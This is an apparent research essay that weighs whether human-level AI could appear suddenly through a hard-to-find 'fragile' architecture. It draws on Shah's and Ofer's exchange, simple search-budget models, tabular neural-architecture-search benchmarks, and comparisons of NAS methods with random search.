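A fragile design is the hardest kind for local search to find, but human-level AI could arrive suddenly without one. A design with good neighbours can also arrive suddenly if few starting points lead to it, or if its neighbours score almost as well but can do much less. Shah could reply that both cases still require something unusual about the space of designs. That is true, and researchers can measure whether real spaces have these features.

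### How much the best result improves with ten times the budget

Shah reasoned that a laboratory with $1 billion can examine up to ten times as many candidates as one with $100 million, or candidates up to ten times as large. He granted that larger models might be enormously more intelligent, but saw no sign of it in machine-learning practice so far. If the laboratory instead examines more candidates, drawn at random, ten times as many draws give at most ten times the chance of finding a human-level design. The expected value of the best find also grows at most tenfold, whether or not the design is fragile.

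A tenfold gain would still be enormous, so Shah added a second step. He modelled the candidates' quality as random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that all $n$ draws fall below some value $x$ is $x^n$, so the expected value of the best draw is

$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With 100 draws this is 0.990, and with 1,000 draws it is 0.999. Shah's point was that the smaller search already does nearly as well as the larger one.

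But this model has a ceiling at 1 and puts many candidates close to it. No search could produce a jump under those conditions, so the assumption guarantees the conclusion. A Pareto distribution, by contrast, has no ceiling and allows rare, very large values. With an index of 2, a draw exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for any $x$ of at least 1. The expected best of $n$ draws is then about $1.77\sqrt{n}$, so taking ten times as many draws multiplies it by about 3.2. An exponential distribution falls between the bounded model and the Pareto, because it allows large values but they become rare much faster than under the Pareto.

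| Distribution of quality | Expected best of 100 | Expected best of 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.01 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| Pareto, index 2 | 17.7 | 56.1 | 3.2 |

Shah expected real distributions to have a larger share of their candidates at the bottom than the uniform distribution does. He said researchers deal with this by using evolutionary search or gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains a network's weights. That is a reasonable description of what they do, but the formula doesn't apply to these methods because it assumes blind draws.

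Even the Pareto case supports a sudden jump less than the ratio suggests. A laboratory that ran searches at $1 million, $10 million and $100 million would see its best result grow by a factor of about 3.2 each time, on average, and could expect the same from the next tenfold increase. A much larger jump would require luck. With this distribution, there is about one chance in 11 that the larger search's best result is more than ten times the smaller search's best. Two tenfold budget increases would normally bring the same improvement, so a laboratory this lucky would be one budget increase ahead of its trend. There is also one chance in 11 that the smaller search does better than the larger one.

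The appropriate distribution depends on what one measures. Accuracy on a test cannot exceed 100 percent, but the economic value of an AI system has no obvious limit, so the same improvement can look small by one measure and large by the other. Suppose that 0.990 and 0.999 are the chances that a system gets one step of a task right, and that a single mistake ruins the task. In a task of 100 steps, the first system succeeds 37 percent of the time and the second 90 percent. In a task of 1,000 steps, the first succeeds less than 0.01 percent of the time and the second 37 percent. Shah's numbers are therefore consistent with a search whose score barely improved further but which went from a useless system to a useful one. In practice the jump would be smaller, since a system that notices its mistakes can correct some of them.

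### Would the smaller search have found a near miss?

Ofer objected that designs that are not fragile can still be very hard to find. For example, human-level designs might make up only one in $10^{10}$ of the architectures a search could end up with. Ten runs would then have about ten times the chance of finding one as a single run. Shah thought the real share would be far smaller, but his main reply was that near misses would be more common, perhaps one in $10^9$, so the search would be more likely to find one of those first.

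These figures are easy to test with independent random draws. Let $p = 10^{-10}$ be the share of human-level designs, and let near misses be $k$ times as common. The smaller search makes $n = 10^8$ draws and the larger one $10^9$. The probability that the smaller search finds at least one near miss is very close to

$$1 - e^{-knp}$$

| Near misses per human-level design ($k$) | Expected number in the smaller search | Chance of finding at least one |
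|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 300 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

With Shah's illustrative factor of ten, the smaller search has about a 9.5 percent chance of finding a near miss, and the larger search has the same chance of finding a human-level design. If the larger search succeeded, the smaller one would have given no warning about nine times out of ten.

Shah was right that a near miss would probably come first. In a long series of blind draws with $k = 10$, the first success of either kind is a near miss ten times out of 11. But the near miss could easily come in the same billion-dollar run as the full success, as Ofer had proposed. For the world to be warned, the near miss has to come from an earlier and cheaper search, which takes a much larger $k$ unless other laboratories are searching too. Ten laboratories making $10^8$ draws each would together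 have a 63 percent chance of finding a near miss even with $k = 10$, though others would be warned only if the laboratory that found it published or sold it.

A warning is reliable if the expected number of near misses in the smaller search is at least three, or $knp \geq 3$, which makes the chance of a warning at least 95 percent. In the example, this requires $k \geq 300$. If human-level designs were ten times as common, the larger search would find one on average, and $k = 30$ would be enough. A success that was unlikely given the search budget is therefore more likely to arrive without warning than one that was probable.

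Shah's argument is much stronger for large spaces. In his example of 1,000 settings with ten options each, he expected near misses to outnumber the best design by several orders of magnitude, so that finding one first was "essentially guaranteed". The number of similar designs supports this, since 9,000 differ from the best design in one setting and about 40 million differ in two. If most of these are nearly as good, $k$ is very large.

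The chance of a warning then depends on how many of the best design's neighbours are nearly as good. A space with ten settings and ten options for each has $10^{10}$ designs, so its single best design makes up one part in $10^{10}$ of the space, the share used in the example. That design has 90 neighbours. If it is fragile and there are no near misses elsewhere in the space, the smaller search cannot find one. If all 90 neighbours are near misses, the chance of finding one is 59 percent. If all designs two edits away are near misses too, there are more than 3,700, and the smaller search is practically certain to find one. The chance of a warning therefore depends on how far one can move from the best design before ability collapses. For this purpose fragility is a matter of degree, although the original argument treated it as a property that a design either has or lacks.

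### Searches that learn from earlier candidates

Ofer pointed out that real searches are not independent draws. Shah thought similar conclusions would hold for them, but said he was not going to build a mathematical model to show it.

In the example of the local search with 1,000 settings, the full run takes about 66,000 edits. A run with a tenth as many edits raises the share of correct settings from 10 percent to about 57 percent. Halfway through the full run, about 98 percent are correct. A design with 98 percent of its settings correct might well be a near miss, but one with 57 percent probably would not be. In this model the near misses appear during the full run, as Ofer said, although the design isn't fragile and the score never jumps.

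The model supports Shah in another way. The laboratory would see the score rise throughout the smaller run and would have good reason to expect a higher score from a bigger one. Its researchers would be unlikely to think they had almost no chance of success, so the statement about the last 30 days would probably hold. People outside the laboratory could still be surprised, because they would not see the scores. The laboratory might also be surprised if ability jumped only when the score passed a high threshold, so that a design with 98 percent of its settings right could do no more than one with 57 percent.

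Dependence between candidates can also make a search do worse than blind draws. If the score leads most runs to the same mediocre local optimum, extra money pays for more time there, and a larger search fails for the same reason as a smaller one. The search would then need a different starting point or a different kind of edit to succeed.

Ofer and Shah ended the exchange fairly close to agreement. Ofer repeated that the large search could find near misses before it found the human-level design. Shah agreed, but maintained that the $100 million search would already have found near misses. He argued that a near miss needs slightly less of whatever quality separates the two searches. His argument is convincing if the smaller search gets most of the way, as in the uniform model, but less convincing if it gets only halfway or if near misses are only ten times as common as the design itself.

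### What would have to be measured

Several measurements would narrow the disagreement:

- the share of designs at each level near the top of the range, which gives both the shape of the tail and the number of near misses for each excellent design
- the loss in score after one, two or more edits to the best design
- the share of starting designs from which local search reaches the best one, and the scores at which the other runs end
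- the best score at each of several budgets, next to that of random search with the same budget
- the relation between the score in a search and what the finished system can do after full training

The last of these is the hardest to get, because laboratories can train thousands of small networks and score them on a standard test, but they cannot fully train thousands of candidates for human-level AI. A smooth relation between designs and test scores would make a fragile architecture less plausible, but it would not show whether the abilities that matter also rise smoothly.

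### Shah's forecasts from 2019 to 2026

Shah expected gradual progress before he made the argument about fragility. In an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he believed that slow takeoff was much more likely than fast takeoff. He also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that there was about a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within two decades, and a 30 to 40 percent chance that it would come from essentially current techniques. He still broadly agreed with what he had said when he summarized the interview for Newsletter 80 about five months later.

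Shah headed the AGI alignment and safety team at Google DeepMind when Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed him, but he spoke only for himself. The episode came out on 2 June 2026, according to Play Podcasts, but Wiblin recorded it on 4 December 2025, so it is evidence of what Shah thought at the end of 2025.

Wiblin asked whether one model could be unexpectedly far ahead of the model before it. Shah called this "pretty unlikely", saying that people had by then seen enough AI development to know that it goes fairly smoothly. This is more direct evidence than his 2020 argument about small steps and fragile designs, but it comes from a period in which developers mostly enlarged and refined one family of systems, so it is weaker evidence about a new kind of architecture.

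Shah does expect an intelligence explosion at some point, in which AI systems speed up research so much that progress feeds on itself. He described progress as smooth relative to its inputs, mainly computing power and labour. If AI systems supplied far more research labour, progress could be very fast in calendar time and still be smooth in this sense. Wiblin's written summary describes the explosion as likely to be gradual and take several years. Shah was a little more tentative in the interview. He was a "slight downvote" on how abrupt it would be, and thought there was a decent chance it would take five to ten years, depending on where one starts counting. Reaching that starting point could take about another decade.

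Part of his reasoning is a distinction between AI as a tool and AI as a larger population of researchers. He told 80,000 Hours that new tools make researchers more productive all the time, and that the usual result is steady progress. Chip designers once drew circuits by hand and now have software that does most of that work, yet chips kept improving at a regular rate, and this took more and more people. A superhuman AI programmer would be a tool, because it would have ideas only about code. An AI with ideas across the whole of AI research is different, because laboratories could copy it and use the gains to run more copies. An automated architecture search looks like a tool by this distinction. It can try far more designs than a person can, but people choose which designs it can consider and how they are trained and tested.

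Shah also expects the first systems that can automate most AI research to be very expensive, perhaps more expensive than human researchers. He imagines a system that is less clever than a person but reasons for an enormous amount of time and explores many dead ends a person would avoid. Costs would then fall, and progress would speed up once the system became cheaper than people. This is a plausible account of how systems like today's would take over research. It would not apply if Byrnes were right that a brain-like algorithm could reach human level on a single consumer graphics card, because the first automated researcher would then already be cheap.

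## Search spaces in which every design has been measured

Most of the measurements that would narrow the disagreement between Shah and Ofer are possible when a search space is small enough for researchers to train every design in it. They publish the scores as a table, called a tabular benchmark, and anyone can then run thousands of searches by looking up the scores.

### Three benchmarks

Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) built the first public table of this kind, *NAS-Bench-101*. Their networks sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, into ten classes. Each network repeats one block, which has at most seven points and nine connections. Two of the points are the input and the output, and each of the others carries one of three operations. The notation can express about 510 million blocks, but most are invalid or duplicate another block, which leaves about 423,000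 distinct designs. The team trained each design three times at each of four training lengths, for a total of more than five million trained networks and over 100 years of computing time on Google's machine-learning chips.

NAS-Bench-201 is the space of 15,625 designs described earlier. Dong and Yang scored every design on CIFAR-10 and on two harder image sets, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet-16-120 (120 classes, with images 16 pixels wide).

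NAS-Bench-301 covers about $10^{18}$ designs, far too many to train, so its scores are estimates from statistical models that learned from a set of trained designs. These estimates are poor evidence about fragility. If an outstanding design had only bad neighbours, the models would probably predict a bad score for it too, unless it was among the designs they learned from.

People also chose which designs went into the two complete tables. Ying and colleagues set their size limits so that the space would still contain blocks like those of ResNet and Inception, two successful networks designed by hand. Most designs in the space classify more than 90 percent of the test images correctly. The best averages 94.32 percent and the ResNet-like block 93.12 percent, so the best design makes about a sixth fewer errors than one people already had. The table can show whether good designs are fragile,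 but it contains no design far ahead of all the others, which is the case that matters most for a sudden jump.

### Climbing the real map and a scrambled one

In *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, White and colleagues started a local search from each of the 15,625 designs in NAS-Bench-201, using CIFAR-10 scores. Each search improved its design by one edit per round until it reached a local optimum. They did this with three sets of scores. The first set averaged each design's three training runs, which removes much of the noise. The second used one run per design, as an ordinary search would. The third replaced every score with a random number, so a design's score was unrelated to its neighbours' scores, as it would be if every design in the space were fragile.

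| Version of the map | Local optima | Rounds per climb | Starts that reach the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs averaged | 21 | 5.36 | 47.4% |
| One run per design | 55 | 4.97 | 6.71% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 2.56 | 0.717% |

White and colleagues also derived how many local optima to expect. A design with error $x$ is a local optimum if all of its $s$ neighbours have larger errors. In a space of $n$ designs, the expected number of local optima is

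$$n\int p(x)\left(\int_x^{\infty} q(x,y)\,dy\right)^{s}dx$$

where $p(x)$ describes how errors are spread over the whole space, and $q(x,y)$ describes how likely a design with error $x$ is to have a neighbour with error $y$. If all errors are random numbers between 0 and 1, the inner integral is $1-x$ and the result is $n/(s+1)$. In NAS-Bench-201 every design has 24 neighbours, so this gives 15,625/25 = 625, close to the 616 that they counted. The same result follows without calculus, because any one of 25 random numbers has a one-in-25 chance of being the best. The averaged map has only 21 local optima, about a thirtieth as many.

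To compare local search with blind sampling, one has to know what a climb costs. As in the earlier worked example, the first round scores 25 designs and each later round about 20 new ones. A climb of $r$ rounds therefore scores about

$$25 + 20(r-1)$$

designs. This slightly overstates the cost, since later rounds overlap a little more. It also assumes that $r$ includes the last round, in which the search finds nothing better. The scrambled map supports that reading, because a calculation for random scores gives about 2.5 rounds when the last one counts. The next table compares each climb with the same number of different designs drawn blindly.

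| Version of the map | Designs scored per climb | Chance that as many blind draws include the best design | Share of climbs that reach it | Advantage of local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs averaged | 112 | 0.72% | 47.4% | 66 times |
| One run per design | 104 | 0.67% | 6.71% | 10 times |
| Random numbers | 56 | 0.36% | 0.717% | 2 times |

A search that kept no record of earlier scores would score between about 60 and 130 designs per climb, and its advantages over blind sampling would be factors of 57, 9 and 1.8. With or without that record, local search is tens of times better than blind sampling on the averaged map and only about twice as good on the scrambled one. That factor of two is presumably an accident of the random numbers that White and colleagues drew, because no order of testing can beat blind draws on average when the scores seen so far give no information about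 the rest.

The same figures imply that finding the best design on the averaged map takes about 240 evaluations if the search restarts from a new random design each time a climb fails. A blind search that never repeats a design takes 7,813 evaluations on average, half of the space.

Shah was therefore right about how fragility affects local search, which loses its advantage when a design's performance is unrelated to that of its neighbours. But the best design in NAS-Bench-201 is not fragile. If it were an isolated peak in an otherwise smooth map, climbs would find it only by starting at it or happening to pass next to it. About 1 percent of climbs would do so, roughly the share that blind sampling achieves, instead of 47.4 percent.

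The scrambled map also shows a limit of Shah's argument. A climb there ends at a design whose score is the best of about 56 random ones, which on average beats 98 percent of the space. Fragility prevents local search from homing in on the best design, but any search that tries enough designs will still find a fairly good one. A design in the top 2 percent counts as a near miss only if the best design is not far ahead of it, which is always the case in these image benchmarks.

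### Noise makes a smooth map look rough

The share of climbs that reach the best design falls from 47.4 percent when each design's score is averaged over three training runs to 6.71 percent when it comes from one run. Designs near the top differ so little that chance variation in a single run can place a slightly worse design above all its neighbours, and the search stops there. Averaging three runs removes many of these false peaks but triples the cost, to about 340 training runs per climb. For nearly the same cost, a laboratory could make three climbs with one run per design, but these would have only about a 19 percent chance of reaching the best design at least once, so averaging is the better use of the money in this space.

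White and colleagues also compared local search with random search and three more elaborate methods, giving each a budget of 300 evaluations and repeating each comparison 200 times. On NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-301, local search beat all of them when the noise was low. At ordinary noise levels it did about as well as Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model to choose the next design to try. On the small ImageNet images, however, every method did worse on the averaged scores, which the team attributed to the very high noise in the original scores.

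An excellent design that seems to have only mediocre neighbours may therefore just have benefited from noise in its training run. Training it again would show whether it did.

Short training runs also distort the ranking of designs. Huang and Li (2023), in *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models*, compared the scores in NAS-Bench-101 at its four training lengths. Of the designs in the top tenth after a third of the full training, 78 percent were also in the top tenth at the end. Their overlap figures imply that this share was about 48 percent after a ninth of the training and 28 percent after a twenty-seventh, compared with 10 percent by chance. A search that relied on very short runs would therefore miss most of the best designs, even if similar designs scored similarly after full training.

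### How far similarity extends

Researchers can measure the smoothness of a search space by taking a long random walk through it, making one edit at a time and recording the accuracy at each step. In a smooth space, designs a few edits apart have similar accuracies, so accuracies recorded a few steps apart are correlated. In NAS-Bench-101, Ying and colleagues found that this correlation was high at short distances but indistinguishable from noise beyond about six edits. In NAS-Bench-201, where no two designs are more than six edits apart, White and colleagues found that it approached zero beyond about 3.5 edits.

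NAS-Bench-201 is so small that it is easy to get within three edits of the best design. Of its designs, 24 are one edit away from the best, 240 are two edits away and 1,280 are three edits away. With the best design itself, that makes 1,545, or about a tenth of the space. Ten random starts have about a 65 percent chance of including at least one of these.

In a large space, only a tiny fraction of designs are within a few edits of any given design. Local search can work there only if similarity extends over more edits as the number of choices grows, or if there are many good designs. Similarity does extend further in the earlier example of 1,000 settings, where every correct setting adds the same amount to the score. The two benchmarks don't settle whether it does in general. Similarity extends about 3.5 edits in the one with six choices per design, and about six edits in NAS-Bench-101, whose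 notation has 26 choices (21 possible connections and five operations).

In NAS-Bench-101, Ying and colleagues found eleven designs that scored so close to the best one that the difference could be noise. Each design can be written in several ways, so these twelve account for 11,570 of the 510 million points, and a random draw has roughly a one in 50,000 chance of hitting one. But 35.4 percent of all points are within six edits of a top design, which the team took as a sign that local search may suit the space.

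The 35.4 percent figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Each point has about 800,000 others within six edits, so if 11,570 points were scattered at random, nearly the whole space would be within six edits of at least one of them. The figure would therefore be just as high if accuracy were unrelated to position. The correlation between neighbours is better evidence, and it has nearly disappeared at six edits.

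### The neighbours of good designs

Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2025), in *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A²M)*, compared NAS-Bench-201 designs at three levels of accuracy with all their one-edit neighbours. The neighbours of high scorers nearly always scored high. The neighbours of medium and low scorers varied much more, in some cases about as much as random pairs of designs. Because the space contains many good designs, a good design could have good neighbours by chance, but a statistical test confirmed that neighbours differ from the space as a whole.

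They also looked for barriers between designs. They took two designs of similar accuracy, $A_1$ and $A_2$, that were three edits apart, and followed every shortest route from one to the other. The barrier is the drop from the average accuracy of the two ends to the lowest accuracy on the way:

$$\frac{\text{Acc}(A_1)+\text{Acc}(A_2)}{2} - \min_{A}\,\text{Acc}(A)$$

On CIFAR-10, the barrier was 0.24 percentage points for a pair at about 94.3 percent accuracy, 22.52 points for a pair at about 86 percent, and 54.14 points for a pair at about 75 percent. The order was the same on the other two image sets, though each figure comes from a single pair.

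Six designs lie between the two ends of each pair. For the best pair, all six must have scored within about a point of the ends, since nothing in the space scores above 94.37 percent. For the worst pair, at least one scored about 21 percent or less, where guessing would give 10 percent. So one or two edits can ruin some designs in this space, but those designs are mediocre. A likely reason is that a good block has several working routes from input to output and can lose one, while a poor block may depend on a single route.

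A sudden arrival through a fragile design would require the opposite. A human-level architecture could still be fragile if it needed several new parts that were useless without each other. NAS-Bench-201 can't be used to test this, because each of its operations works without the others.

Gambella and colleagues extended the measurement to the DARTS space, the $10^{18}$ designs whose accuracy NAS-Bench-301 estimates. They took designs that two search methods had found and trained 30 random one-edit neighbours of each.

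| Image set | Search method | Accuracy of the design found | Worst of 30 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DARTS | 91.92% | 91.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | A²M | 92.77% | 92.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | DARTS | 73.50% | 70.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | A²M | 74.70% | 73.80% |

None of these edits ruined a design, but 30 neighbours are a small sample. If a tenth of all single edits were ruinous, there would still be about a 4 percent chance of seeing none in 30. The team also stopped training each network when it had fitted the training images to a fixed degree, so a neighbour that learned much more slowly could still look almost as good. And because these designs came from searches, the sample might leave out any excellent design with bad neighbours, which both search methods could have missed.

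### A rougher space

NAS-Bench-101 is less smooth than NAS-Bench-201. Huang and Li counted 5,908 local optima among the roughly 359,000 designs that use all seven points. Each of these designs has at most 31 neighbours, so random scores would give at least 11,000 local optima. The actual count is about half the random count or less, compared with a thirtieth for NAS-Bench-201 with averaged scores. Some of the extra roughness could be noise, because Huang and Li cannot have used the test scores averaged over three runs. Their data include thousands of designs above 94.3 percent, while the best three-run average is 94.32 percent.

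They still considered the space easy to search. A climb took 3.04 steps on average, and half of all starting points led to a design with more than 94.3 percent accuracy, better than 98.58 percent of the designs in the space. Better local optima also tended to be reached from more starting points. From most local optima, changing two parts of the design at once and climbing again led to a different optimum more than half the time, but rarely to a better one if the design was already good.

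But random sampling does about as well by this standard. Forty-nine random draws have an even chance of including a design in the top 1.42 percent, and a climb that scores every neighbour for three steps probably has to score about as many designs or more. When good designs are common, a search can succeed without using any information from neighbours, so its success is only weak evidence that the map is smooth.

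In *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search*, Den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues (2020) compared local search, random search and two evolutionary methods on NAS-Bench-101, looking for networks that were both accurate and small. The differences between the methods were negligible. The researchers then built a different search space, in which each network has 14 positions with three options each, and measured all 208,537 distinct networks on two image sets. In this space, local search clearly beat random search and nearly matched the evolutionary methods.

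The gap came largely from small networks. One of the three options passes the numbers on unchanged, so a small network needs that option in most positions. Only about one random draw in 250 has it in ten or more of the 14. Local search gets there by replacing one layer after another. These networks are rare without being fragile, which is the case in which small steps have the greatest advantage over blind draws. (How much published search methods gained over random search in larger spaces is a separate question.)

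A company blog post on an earlier version of the work by White and colleagues, *local search is state of the art for neural architecture search benchmarks* (2020), was more cautious. After a comparison with the larger DARTS space, it suggested that the existing benchmarks may be too small or too simple to distinguish between search methods. If so, the success of local search on them may be due as much to the benchmarks as to the method.

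### Beyond image networks

Maps of architectures leave out the training method, which is where Byrnes's missing idea may lie. Huang and Li made more than 1,500 maps, most of which cover training settings and similar choices, such as how fast a model learns, for six kinds of model. These maps were smoother than NAS-Bench-101. Similar settings gave similar results, and the best settings formed a broad plateau. But Huang and Li deliberately included only commonly used settings, so none of the maps would cover a new kind of training method.

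No one seems to have published a comparable map of architectures for language models. In 2025, Gambella and colleagues listed NAS-Bench-NLP, a benchmark for language tasks, among the spaces still to be examined with their method. Training every design at the size of a current language model would be far too expensive, so any complete map would have to use small models. It would miss architectures whose advantage appears only at large scale.

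*Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025), the closest recent work, examines programs instead of networks. It maps the algorithms that language models produce when asked to solve a problem and improve on earlier attempts. The landscapes were rugged, with many local optima, especially when the task was to invent rules of thumb for problems such as scheduling and routing. Their shape also varied a good deal with the task and the language model. So not every space that an automated search might explore is as smooth as NAS-Bench-201. However, many of the local optima were about equally good, so moving from one to another would have gained little.

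## How much architecture search gained over chance

One of Shah's premises in 2020 was that extra money for neural architecture search (NAS) had bought only fairly small improvements. The evidence at the time came mostly from image recognition, where some searches between 2016 and 2019 had each used thousands of days of computing time. Their results can be compared with the best hand-made designs, with random search on the same budget, and with searches that used much less computing time.

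### The first large search

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller generates a design one choice at a time. For each layer, it chooses the number of filters, their height and width, and which earlier layers feed into that layer. It makes each choice at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights and earlier choices.

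Zoph and Le then trained the resulting network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured its accuracy on another 5,000. The cube of that accuracy was the controller's reward, $R$. After each batch of $m$ networks, the controller's weights $\theta$ moved in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

where $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the choices that describe a network and $b$ is a running average of earlier results. If a network does better than average, its choices become more probable, and if it does worse, they become less probable. Learning from rewards in this way is called reinforcement learning. The controller can propose a design unlike any it has tried, so this is not strictly local search. But it works only if designs that share choices with good designs tend to be good too, which would not be true of a fragile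 design.

The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics chips (GPUs). It took 28 days, according to a follow-up paper, so it used 22,400 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one chip running for one day).

People still contributed a good deal to the result. When the controller chose only filters and connections, its best network had 15 layers and an error rate of 5.50 percent. Letting it also choose how far each filter moves between positions enlarged the search space, and the best error rate was higher, at 6.01 percent. Zoph and Le then allowed two image-shrinking layers at fixed positions and had the controller design layers in groups of three, which lowered the error rate to 4.47 percent. When they added 40 filters to every layer by hand, it fell to 3.65 percent.

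The first large search roughly matched what people could already design by hand. The most similar hand-made network, a version of a design called DenseNet, had an error of 3.74 percent, which is nine more mistakes on the 10,000 test images than the searched network made. Another version of DenseNet, which used its weights more efficiently, beat the search with an error of 3.46 percent. A different version of the search paper's abstract, which Google's research site lists under Zoph (2017), gives the searched network's error as 3.84 percent, slightly worse than the best hand-made design.

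Zoph and Le also altered their 15-layer network to see how much its details mattered. Connecting every layer to every later one raised the error from 5.50 to 5.56 percent. Removing all the connections that skip a layer raised it to 7.97 percent. This design was not fragile, since the network still classified at least 92 percent of the images correctly after either change, and both changes were much bigger than a single edit.

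### A smaller space and a better result

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) got much better results with less computation by fixing the network's overall plan and having the controller design only two small blocks, which the network repeats many times. The controller chose from 13 operations that the team had picked because they were common in published networks. The search ran on CIFAR-10, and the team then stacked more copies of the best blocks to classify the larger photographs of ImageNet. They called the result NASNet. The search used 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, which was less than a tenth of the earlier total, though the chips were faster.

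| Test | Error of best published hand design | Error of NASNet | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.56% | 2.40% | 6% |
| ImageNet, large networks | 18.5% | 17.3% | 6% |
| ImageNet, networks small enough for phones | 29.1% | 26.0% | 11% |

NASNet's improvement on large ImageNet networks gave it the same error rate as SENet, a hand-designed network that was still unpublished, although SENet needed 78 percent more computation per image. Another group had therefore matched NASNet's accuracy at about the same time without an automated search.

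Part of NASNet's lead on CIFAR-10 also came from training. Its 2.40 percent error includes the effect of cutout, a technique that blanks out part of each training image. Cutout lowered NASNet's error by 0.57 percentage points, while its lead over the best hand-made network, Shake-Shake, was only 0.16 points. Without cutout, Shake-Shake did better, with an error of 2.86 percent compared with 2.97 percent for a NASNet of about the same size. An architecture's rank can therefore depend on a training technique unrelated to the search.

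The same happened in language modelling. Zoph and Le also searched for a better recurrent cell, the unit that a language model of that time applied at each word. Their best model had a perplexity of 62.4 on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, compared with the previous best of 66.0. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.) But a later comparison lists a perplexity of 57.3 for a better-trained model that used the LSTM, a hand-made cell from 1997. The best LSTM in Zoph and Le's list had 68.5. Better training and tuning therefore improved the old design by about three times as much as the search improved on the previous best, though the new cell might have improved with the same treatment.

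### A controlled test against random search

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) compared reinforcement learning, evolution and random search in the NASNet space to find out how much the search method itself contributed. All three used the same code to build and train networks. The team ran each method five times, and each run trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs over about seven days.

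The evolutionary method keeps a population of 100 trained designs. In each round it draws 25 of them at random, picks the most accurate, and changes one operation or connection in a copy of it. It then trains the new design, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member. Removing the oldest instead of the worst guards against lucky training runs, because a design can last only if its descendants inherit it and it does well each time it is retrained.

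Both evolution and reinforcement learning beat random search. Evolution improved faster at first, but the two ended with similar accuracy and seemed to be approaching the same limit. When the networks were made larger and trained for longer, the evolved ones were still more accurate than those from random search, with about the same computation per image. This is good evidence that, in this space, a search can learn from the designs it has already tried. Part of what evolution learned was to send unusually many connections directly to the output of the block. When Real and colleagues varied this number separately, accuracy rose with it. A general pattern like this can guide a search from many starting points, but a search for an isolated design would have no such pattern to follow.

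Architecture search did modestly better than chance. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with random search in the same space. After short training, the best networks from reinforcement learning were just over one percentage point more accurate than the best from random search. Elsewhere in the paper, they described random search as only slightly worse. *A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) lists a similar comparison for an evolutionary method. The evolved design reached 79.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, and a random design from the same space reached 79.0 percent, with 300 GPU-days used for each. The best hand-made network in the same list reached 81.5 percent.

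The best network from the evolutionary search, AmoebaNet-A, reached 82.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet, against 82.7 percent for NASNet at the same size. Making AmoebaNet-A about five times larger raised its accuracy to 83.9 percent, a gain of 1.1 points, compared with 0.1 from the new search.

### Stronger versions of random search

Many later papers claimed a larger advantage over random search, but they had often compared their methods with very few random designs. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, pointed out that one leading team had tried a single random design. The team behind DARTS, a popular method, had tried 24 for images and eight for language. (DARTS keeps all the possible operations active in a weighted blend, adjusts the blend during training, and finally keeps the operations with the largest weights.)

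Li and Talwalkar tested two stronger forms of random search in the DARTS space. To save computation, one form trains each random design for a single pass through the data, keeps the best quarter, trains those for four times as long, and so on. This let them try more than 700 designs for images and more than 300 for language with about the same computation as DARTS.

Their other method shares weights by building one large network that contains every design in the space. At each training step, it picks a random design and updates only the weights that design uses. It can then use the shared weights to score thousands of random designs and fully train only the most promising.

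When Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS on CIFAR-10, its error averaged 2.78 percent, compared with 2.85 percent for random search with shared weights and 3.03 percent for random search with early stopping. The DARTS team's own random baseline had an error of 3.29 percent, so about half of DARTS's apparent advantage over chance disappeared when random search with early stopping got a comparable budget. On Penn Treebank, random search with shared weights did slightly better than DARTS, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.9.

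These small differences depend partly on luck. Six runs of the weight-sharing method on CIFAR-10 gave an average error of 2.92 percent, or 14 more misclassified images per 10,000 than DARTS. A second run on Penn Treebank gave a perplexity of 56.5, which put DARTS ahead again. Li and Talwalkar also trained the designs from four DARTS runs for longer, and the design that ranked best after 100 passes through the data ranked worst after 600.

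The original claims were hard to check because papers left out important details. Li and Talwalkar examined twelve papers on new NAS methods from three leading conferences in 2018 and 2019. Six included the search code, but none included the random seeds needed to repeat a run, so nobody could reproduce any of the twelve exactly. Most also reported only the best design, apparently from a single run, so readers couldn't tell whether the method was good or just lucky.

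### How far the criticism goes

Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) replaced the search with random wiring, generating the connections of image networks with standard random-graph formulas like those used to model social networks. Some of these networks performed as well as the best of the time. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (Biderman and Scheirer, 2020) recounts this experiment and concludes that NAS "by and large does not work". It complains that more than three quarters of the papers citing Xie's group treated the result as a success for NAS.

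Biderman and Scheirer also describe a replication of eight NAS systems on five image datasets. In it, none of the systems clearly beat a simple baseline, and training settings changed the results in the DARTS space more than improvements to the architecture did. They attribute the replication to Den Ottelander and colleagues, but the description doesn't fit that paper, which compared local search with three other methods on two benchmarks. They probably meant a 2019 study by Yang and colleagues.

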